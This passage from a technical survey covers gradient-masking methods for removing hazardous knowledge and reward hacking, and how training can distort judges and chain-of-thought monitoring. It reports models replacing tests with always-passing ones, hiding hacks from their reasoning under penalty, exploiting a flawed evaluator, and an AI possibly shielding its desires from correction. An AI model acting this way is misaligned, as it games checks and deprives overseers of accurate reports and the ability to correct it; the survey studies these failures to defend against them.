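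2. Sort the training text into three groups: text that is clearly about the target subject, text that clearly isn't, and unlabeled text, which includes every uncertain case.
3. Train with a different procedure for each group, as in the table.
4. Set the designated parameters to zero.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target subject | Whole network | Gradients of general parameters set to zero | Designated parameters |
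| Other subjects | Designated parameters set to zero | Ordinary | General parameters |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Ordinary | All parameters |

The second row trains the model in the state it will be in after the deletion.

### Masking parameters or activations

The code from Cloud and colleagues masks gradients at a layer's outputs, or activations. SGTM lets back-propagation finish and then sets the gradients of the general parameters to zero. To see the difference, take a layer with one general unit and one designated unit:

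general unit = 2 × x, designated unit = 1 × x

y = 3 × general unit + 1 × designated unit

If x is 1, y is 7. With a target of 6 and a squared loss, the slope of the loss with respect to y is 2. For an example about the target subject, the slopes are:

| Slope for | No mask | General unit's activation masked | General parameters masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General unit's input weight (2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
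| General unit's output weight (3) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Designated unit's input weight (1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Designated unit's output weight (1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x, the signal to earlier layers | 14 | 2 | 14 |

Masking the activation still lets text update the general unit's output weight when it shouldn't, because that weight lies between the blocked point and the loss. In a language model, the output weights are the down-projection weights, which carry each layer's results back to the residual stream. The activation mask also cuts the gradient reaching earlier layers from 14 to 2, which distorts the updates to designated parameters in those layers. Masking the parameters avoids both problems because it freezes them for one example at a time, while gradients pass through them as usual.

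Shilov and colleagues compared the methods by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The older method's losses at the end of training were similar to those of a filtered model only 20% of the way through training. The older method also left some layers unmasked, so the position of the mask can't explain the whole gap. A version of SGTM that differed only in letting the down-projection weights learn from all the data gave a worse trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge.

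### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles a classifier had labeled as biology. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which drops the biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

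Each final loss was converted into a compute penalty, which is how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% or 6% | −10% | −15% |

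The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as both 5% and 6%. It attributes the 6% to the masking operations, but the figure is calculated from the loss, so it measures slower learning, not extra running time. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because they were trained on other articles in the time saved. For a developer choosing between SGTM and a filter, SGTM's penalty is therefore well above 6%.

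To test how thoroughly the biology knowledge had been removed, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology until it matched the unfiltered model. One of the methods they tested was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts a finished model's internal values for the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
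| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at a similar level of general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM removed some knowledge only shallowly.

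Even before the deletion, the SGTM model was missing much of the biology. Its compute penalty on biology was 85%, because biology articles could train only a small part of the network. This is a problem if the developer wants to give vetted users the full version, though not if it wants only the public model. A looser setting, with more designated units and fewer masked gradients, cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion still reached 88%.

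### What happens to text without a label

If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from that paper like any other. In SGTM, an unlabeled virology paper also updates every parameter, but the general parameters seem to retain little of it.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove and leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. After deletion, they asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to do equally well:

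leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / unlabeled Spanish tokens in training

Leakage here is unrelated to leakage in concept bottleneck models. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, a 64-million-parameter SGTM model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Across models from 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models consistently leaked less.

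These figures are probably too low. Deleting part of a network can make Spanish words less likely than random guessing would, which raises the loss without removing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere by adjusting the output probabilities after deletion, but not in the leakage measurements. Spanish also has many words that English lacks, so it should be easier to separate than biology. The larger models also trained on more text, so their size may not be the only reason they leaked less.

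Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind such results absorption. In their account, training on labeled examples first builds useful features in the designated parameters. Those features then help predict related unlabeled text. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

Suppose a model's output is g + d, where g is a general parameter and d is the parameter designated for a target subject. Both start at 0, and the correct output for every example about that subject is 1. Half of these examples are labeled as being about the subject and update only d, while the unlabeled half update both parameters. Each step is proportional to the remaining error, so d grows twice as fast as g, and training ends with d at 2/3 and g at 1/3. Deleting d therefore leaves an output of 1/3. If a filter removed the labeled half instead, training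 on the unlabeled half would bring the output to 1.

In this example, an unlabeled case trains g and d equally. The general part learns less only because d has already removed some of the error. The forest experiment supports this explanation through a comparison with a method called DEMix, which runs the designated part only on labeled text, so that part can't reduce the error on unlabeled text. Deleting it raised the loss on forest stories only when all of them were labeled.

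Shilov and colleagues propose a stronger effect, in which unlabeled text mostly updates the designated parameters once these have specialized. With all masks off, they measured the size of each group's gradient relative to its parameters. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the general ones. But in the general parameters, its relative gradients were nearly as large as those from English text. This is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. They also took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels.

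Later work hasn't settled the question. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no strong separation of gradient sizes in exploratory runs and described their evidence for absorption as weak.

### When the rest of the network depends on the deleted part

The model should still handle ordinary text after d is deleted. But if d contributes to the output on that text during training, g learns only the remainder, so deleting d removes a part of the output that g never learned to produce.

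In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used gradient masking to isolate text that a model had memorized. They trained a model on 100 children's stories, shown 128 times each, along with 20,000 other stories. The repeated stories updated one set of feed-forward units, and the other stories updated the remaining units.

Even before deletion, the model was clearly worse on new stories than one trained normally. The repeated stories made up nearly 40% of its training text, and most units couldn't learn ordinary English from them. Deleting the memorization units made the model worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that deletion can't recover a network that was never trained on the memorized example. The masks separate the updates, but the memorization unit's output is still part of the forward pass,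 so it affects the error from which the other units learn.

SGTM guards against this dependence by switching off the designated parameters for some of the ordinary text. In the Wikipedia experiment, it did this for only 10% of the non-biology text, and the model retained its general knowledge well after the deletion. The other objection still applies, because a biology article also teaches grammar and chemistry, and SGTM keeps the general parameters from learning either from that article. The model loses little when biology is 3.7% of the text, but it would lose far more if the unwanted text were a large or especially valuable share.

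Ghosal and colleagues' own method, MemSinks, lets most units learn from everything. In their small experiments, 70% of the feed-forward units were always on and the other 30% formed a pool. Each document switches on its own fixed subset of the pool. Other documents rarely disturb that subset, so it can gradually memorize the document's exact wording. In the shared units, training on other text partly erases the memorized wording between repetitions, while general patterns survive because they keep recurring. The developer deletes the whole pool after training.

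MemSinks was tested on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After the pool was deleted, the model handled new stories about as well as one trained normally, and at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones was closed. A good part of the memorization may therefore remain. The method also needs to recognize repeated documents; it tolerated errors in 10% of the document labels but worked much less well at 50%.

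### Larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each model has a main network and a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module. By design, it sometimes updates the main network too, with a set probability that was one half in their experiments at 800 million parameters.

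The score for a model's knowledge is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. With half of the labels missing, the score for deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. General text teaches a model something about every subject, so even a perfect filter would not bring the score to 0.

With complete labels, masking had no clear advantage in removing a subject over a simpler method, which trains the network on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each subject. However, the modules combined better than the adapters. Switching on all four modules left the virology score unchanged, whereas adding up several adapters made the model worse at everything.

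As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, their knowledge of deleted subjects fell further behind that of an ordinary model. The same was true of filtered models. This trend is less certain at 2 and 5 billion parameters, where Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. They attribute the advantage when labels are missing to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly. A single training run with modules can replace five separately filtered models and takes a fifth of the compute.

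### Moving knowledge in a model that is already trained

All of these methods start from an untrained network, so they cannot be applied to models that have already been trained. Masked training can add new knowledge to chosen parameters of a trained model. *LACUNA* (2026) adds invented personal details this way, using a separate mask for each of six groups of people, to test whether unlearning methods change the right parameters. Moving knowledge that is already spread through the network is harder.

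Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, attempt it in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has three main steps:

1. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text, and weaken the originals.
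2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new ones switched off. Both kinds train the router, and extra losses steer hazardous text to the new experts. Attention and other shared parameters stay frozen.
3. Delete the new experts and clean up what remains with a light use of RMU.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

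| Model | Version | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| | REX, new experts attached | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| | REX, new experts deleted | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | Original | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| | REX, new experts attached | 61.9 | 82.4 |
| | REX, new experts deleted | 29.6 | 81.0 |

Jin and colleagues report that deletion lowers Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. That figure is the difference between the two REX versions. The total drop from the original model is 5.2 points, much of it in subjects close to biology.

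In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold something that the biology score depended on. But more than half of the total drop came from RMU, the kind of unlearning that was easy to reverse in the Wikipedia model.

After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the REX version of Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. For Intern-S2, REX rose from 29.6% to 55.0% and RMU from 37.4% to 82.0%. The rise was smaller with REX in both cases, but the REX models had the new experts attached during this fine-tuning and removed afterwards, so the experts could take up any hazardous knowledge that came back. The comparison doesn't measure what would happen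 if a member of the public fine-tuned the released model without those experts.

### Routing behavior instead of knowledge

Ward and colleagues use masks to control which parameters learn reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning earns rewards in ways its designers didn't intend. Ward and colleagues attach two small adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete, and a monitor flags some of the hacks. Flagged answers train only the adapter to be deleted, and all other answers train both.

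The method, GRAFT, doubles the gradient from flagged answers. The usual optimizer would undo this, because it divides each update by the typical size of the gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate the typical size from the original gradients, before masking and doubling.

In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model had to return an arithmetic expression along with the code that tests it. The monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed the check that each number appears only once. Penalizing flagged answers stopped the first hack, but the model learned the second and used it about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, hacking of every kind was close to zero after deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. With two adapters but no routing, the model still hacked in about 22% of cases.

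This is weak evidence about absorption, because the second hack never spread during training. The model already earned full reward from the first, so switching would not have raised its reward. A test on a model with 32 billion parameters is more informative. That model learned from a fixed set of recorded solutions, and nearly half of the unlabeled ones contained hacks. After deletion, it never hacked in 99 new tasks, even when told to. Under the same instruction, a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time, and one with two adapters but no routing did so about 80% of the time. Without the instruction, most methods rarely hacked and the differences were small. Ward and colleagues trained one model per method.

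Part of GRAFT's training also runs with the second adapter switched off, much as in SGTM. When Ward and colleagues skipped this step, performance on the intended task after deletion fell to almost zero in two of six small test environments, but skipping it made no significant difference in the arithmetic task.

Deleting an adapter can remove useful skills, because honest answers train both adapters. In some settings, the model came to produce only hacks during training, which left no honest answers to learn from. The remaining adapter can also learn undetected hacks if they are too unlike the detected ones.

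## Can blocked gradients keep training from distorting what overseers rely on?

People who oversee an AI system often rely on things that training can change. One is a learned judge, a network that scores the system's behavior. Another is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that checking this reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and answers.

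A judge or a chain of thought is useful to overseers only if training doesn't change it to look good. Training can distort them by three routes:

- Direct scoring: the loss or reward depends on the judge or the reasoning, and training can change it.
- Shared parameters: training scores something else, such as the final answer, but changes parameters that also produce the reasoning.
- Exploitation: the judge never changes, and the system learns to do things that the judge wrongly approves.

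### Where to block when a judge trains a system

Suppose a system outputs a single number, a, which training can adjust directly. A judge with one parameter, c, scores it as c × a. The loss is −c × a, so training raises the score. With a = 2 and c = 0.5, the score is 1 and the slopes of the loss are as follows.

| Intervention | Slope for a (system) | Slope for c (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −2 |
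| Freeze c | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient on the score | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient on a where it enters the judge | 0 | −2 |

If no gradients are blocked and the step size is 0.1, a becomes 2.05 and c becomes 0.7. The score rises from 1 to 1.435, but the original judge would have given the new output only 1.025, so nearly all of the increase comes from the judge giving higher scores to the same output.

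Freezing the judge solves this because gradients still pass through it to the system that needs to learn. A stop-gradient on the score also protects the judge, but then the system learns nothing. The last row is the worst choice because only the judge learns, and it learns to give higher scores.

Language models usually learn from a judge by reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the judge. The model writes a response by drawing one token after another at random from its probabilities, and the judge returns a number, the reward. A simple version of the loss for one response is

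loss = −(reward − average reward) × log(probability of the response)

The reward acts like the blocked condition of a rule. It sets the size of each update, and here also the direction, but no gradient flows through it. The judge therefore stays fixed, and a stop-gradient inside it would change nothing. The reasoning would still be unprotected, because if the judge reads it, training makes whatever reasoning the judge scores highly more probable.

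### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google had an accident of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

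| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted hacking-related terms would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the reasoning also became less explicit about the hacks still mentioned.

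In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. One small run can't show how fast mentions would decline in a larger model.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated scan found that judges had seen the model's chain of thought (CoT) in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the CoT to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

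OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the judges' scores, and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

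The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements while the judge's average score hardly changes. The review imagines that 0.1% of the affected responses mention a dangerous goal and that the judge marks down only those. Every update from such a response would make the mention less likely. The affected judge graded 1.5% of the responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so these cases would make up 0.0015% of the total (the review's figure is ten times too high). If the run used ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses, that would still be about 150 million tokens. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this case unlikely but could not share their reasons.

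Developers can check before training whether the reward calculation receives the model's reasoning. Redwood's post on Anthropic suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of responses and checking whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward calculation receives. Reading those examples would almost certainly have revealed an error affecting 8% of them. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of examples, and a sample of 100 would miss an error that rare about 99% of the time.

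### Scoring only the answer

Hiding the reasoning from the judge ends direct scoring, but the reward for an answer can still change the reasoning that came before it. A response is a piece of reasoning followed by an answer, so

log(probability of the response) = log(probability of the reasoning) + log(probability of the answer, given the reasoning)

The loss multiplies both terms by the same reward, even though the judge saw only the answer. When an answer scores well, training makes the reasoning that led to it more likely too.

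Suppose a model is solving problems by a shortcut that its designers don't want. With probability p, its reasoning mentions the shortcut. The answer then often mentions it as well, and the judge approves only 40% of these answers. When the reasoning leaves the shortcut out, the judge approves 60%. The average reward is

0.4 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.2 × p

Its slope with respect to p is −0.2, so training makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut in its reasoning, even though nobody scored the reasoning. If explicit reasoning instead helped the model reach answers that the judge approved, and the two approval rates were reversed, the slope would be +0.2 and training would make the model more likely to mention the shortcut.

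Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A designer could use such measurements to learn whether a particular reward favors or discourages open reasoning.

### Separating the reward or the parameters

One way to protect the reasoning is to divide the reward. Let T be the reward for solving the task and P the judge's penalty for an undesirable answer. The tokens of the reasoning receive only T, and the tokens of the answer receive T − P. Leaving out the average rewards, the loss is

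−T × log(probability of the reasoning) − (T − P) × log(probability of the answer, given the reasoning)

In the example, suppose the model solves the task equally often with either kind of reasoning, so the penalty causes the whole gap between 40% and 60%. The slope for p is then 0 instead of −0.2. The penalty still trains the model to write better answers, but it no longer rewards reasoning for leading to answers that avoid the penalty.

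This is another semi-gradient, because the update ignores the reasoning's effect on the size of the penalty. Training no longer shapes the reasoning to avoid the penalty, so it can settle on a lower total reward than it would have reached with an undivided reward.

Even when the reward is divided, a penalty on the answer can still change the reasoning if the two share parameters. The designer can prevent this by using separate parameters for each, for example one network to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. The penalty then trains only the second network. Gradient routing could create a similar separation within a single model by masking the updates from answer tokens.

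Both remedies are needed. If the networks were separate but the reward was not split, the penalty on the answer would still multiply the log-probability of the reasoning and so train the first network.

Even with both in place, the reasoning may stop explaining the answer, because the second network reads the reasoning but does not have to follow it. If the reasoning proposes a shortcut that the judge penalizes, training could teach the second network to take the shortcut and describe the solution differently, or to do its own reasoning within the answer. An overseer would see honest reasoning but know less about where the answer came from. Besides protecting the text from distortion, the designer must therefore check that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

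### Evidence on training with answers alone

According to Redwood's review, reinforcement learning on a model's outputs has been observed to also affect its reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that this effect matters more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI. It warns outside campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on such direct grading, since preventing it may not be enough.

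In Redwood's post on Anthropic, one author guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of training on outputs. In the author's account, the models don't distinguish sharply between the space for thinking and the space for the answer, and they sometimes think in the answer. If so, penalizing the answer would also penalize some of the reasoning, no matter what the designers hid from the judge. The author reports no experiment that isolates the cause.

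Training on answers doesn't always make reasoning less informative. Earlier work found that when models are trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check, monitorability sometimes improves early in training, without any reward for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) confirmed this but found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially on how diverse the data are and whether they include instruction-following tasks. Models that became better at solving problems did not necessarily become more transparent.

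They attribute the improvement mainly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the written reasoning. A higher monitorability score may therefore mean that the reasoning has become a better guide to the answer without contributing more to it.

According to the same review, distorted reasoning can also spread from one model to another. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a new model can learn to imitate reasoning that earlier training had altered. Blocking gradients during the new model's reinforcement learning would not prevent this, because the altered reasoning is in the training data.

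### A fixed judge with the wrong idea

A judge can mislead its designers even if it stays unchanged. An experiment with a simple computer game shows how. Human figures enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them out on the right before they die. The player can make the leading figure drill through an obstacle or explode. An explosion clears obstacles but kills that figure and any others nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen, and each explosion makes a large yellow frowning face appear to show disapproval.

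The experimenter recorded a person playing well and trained an evaluator to recognize rescues from the frames just before and after each one. The evaluator was almost perfectly accurate on recordings kept out of training. The experimenter then trained an AI player to maximize its score from the evaluator. The player quickly learned to blow up the figures one after another.

The evaluator had mostly learned to detect the growth of the yellow bar. In altered frames, it often reported a rescue when the bar grew and nobody had escaped, but rarely when someone escaped and the bar stayed the same. The frowning face covered the bar with a large patch of yellow, and the evaluator responded more strongly to that patch than to a real rescue. The mistake could not show up in the validation recordings, because in all of them the bar grew exactly when a figure escaped.

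*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case with a similar cause. Designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

A stop-gradient could not have helped in the rescue game, because the player's training never changed the evaluator and there was no gradient to block. The drift test described earlier would also have detected no problem, since the evaluator's parameters and its outputs on old recordings stayed the same. But the situations that the evaluator had to judge had changed.

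### Checking and correcting the judge

To measure that change, the experimenter collected the frames that the evaluator scored highest in the original recordings and in the AI player's games, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learned to do this almost immediately. It took longer to learn to distinguish the game's first ten levels from its next ten, so the high-scoring frames differed more than levels ordinarily do. This does not prove that the evaluator is wrong, because the player might have found a better way to rescue people, but the designer can use the result to decide what to inspect.

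The experimenter then retrained the evaluator with the player's high-scoring frames as examples of non-rescues. A new player trained on this evaluator drilled all the time and saved nearly everyone. Training a player on the lower of the old and new evaluators' scores worked about as well. Training one on a weighted mix of the two scores, with the old evaluator's counted double, was disastrous.

The corrected evaluator had still learned the wrong concept of a rescue. A programmer who reran the experiment tested evaluators on two kinds of altered frames and got these average responses.

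| Evaluator | Bar grows, nobody escapes | Someone escapes, bar doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.578 | Near 0 |
| Retrained on the player's frames as negatives | 0.597 | Near 0 |

The new evaluator no longer rewarded explosions, but it still responded to the bar rather than the escape. The programmer suggests that frames from real games can't correct this, because the bar grows whenever a figure escapes. Negative examples can remove a particular exploit, but they don't teach the evaluator to distinguish the escape from the bar's growth.

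The programmer added artificial frames in which someone escapes while the bar stays still, and labeled them as rescues. As few as 40 were enough to raise the evaluator's response to such escapes above zero. Its response when only the bar grew fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although no frame of that kind had been labeled as wrong. A designer can make these artificial frames only after noticing that the bar's growth and the escape always occur together, which is easier in a small game than in a judge of language or real-world behavior.

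### When to stop updating an AI's desires

In the game, the evaluator's error existed before the AI player began to learn, but it mattered only because of the player's training. A designer might therefore stop training the player before it finds the error. Steven Byrnes considers this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

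Byrnes describes a type of AI that doesn't exist yet, with two learning processes modeled on the brain. One learns how the world works, and Byrnes thinks it must keep running if the AI is to do anything important. The other adjusts the AI's desires until they predict the reward, much as temporal-difference learning trains a value function. The longer this second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its errors, a problem Byrnes calls over-sculpting. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the AI may come to want to force people to approve.

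Freezing the parameters that hold the AI's desires, by setting the second process's learning rate to zero at some point, would limit the problem. But Byrnes doubts that there is a good time to do it. Stopping early helps with ordinary overfitting because a network tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the accidental details. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that a desire the designers want is simpler than similar desires they don't want. An AI might well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because it can directly observe people's annoyance at being misled, and its desires would then be wrong from the first update.

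The rescue game fits this part of the argument because its evaluator rewarded growth of the bar from the start. Stopping the player's training sooner would have made the player less skilled, but would not have taught it to value rescues.

Byrnes finds selective stopping more promising and suggests that human compassion may depend on it. In this account, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when a person is physically present but keeps working when nobody is there. So someone who thinks about an absent friend's suffering still feels bad, and does not unlearn that reaction just because harming an absent friend has no consequences. As in gradient masking, only chosen experiences update the detector.

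An AI might also limit the updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, as people avoid cigarettes so they don't become addicted. This helps if its desires are good, but keeps the designers from correcting them if they are bad.

### The danger of stopping too soon

Too few updates bring problems of their own, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. The smaller problem is that it is hard to predict what the AI will want when the updates stop, because that depends on the order in which it acquired its desires, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in training.

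The larger problem is that concepts change as the AI learns. Suppose the designers find the AI's concept of human flourishing, make it strongly desirable, and prevent other desires from competing with it. The concept still changes with everything the AI learns about the world. As with the frozen output layer whose inputs were swapped, the link between the concept and the desire stays the same while the concept comes to mean something else.

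Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of how they use such words themselves. When people ask whether an unfamiliar situation is an example of human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions to it, so the concept seems to extend naturally to new cases. An AI without those reactions would have only the associations it had learned so far, and might extend them in ways people would find plainly wrong.

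One person who replied to the post disputes this, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already use moral intuitions from their training to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases. They add that much of human morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning rather than instinct. For most of history, people saw slaves suffer daily without objecting to slavery. If moral concepts can grow out of what people write and argue, an AI could perhaps learn to extend them too.

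In a footnote, Byrnes answers a related objection, that a language model may judge strange science-fiction scenarios sensibly. These scenarios are not new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Byrnes expects truly new situations to arise, as different from today's world as today's world is from ancient Egypt.

Neither side has an experiment that settles this, and tests on current models can cover only situations someone has already thought of. Byrnes expects serious and obvious failures if updates stop too soon, but admits to having no precise argument for this. Others expect a slower decline, or a future that is merely less good than it could have been.
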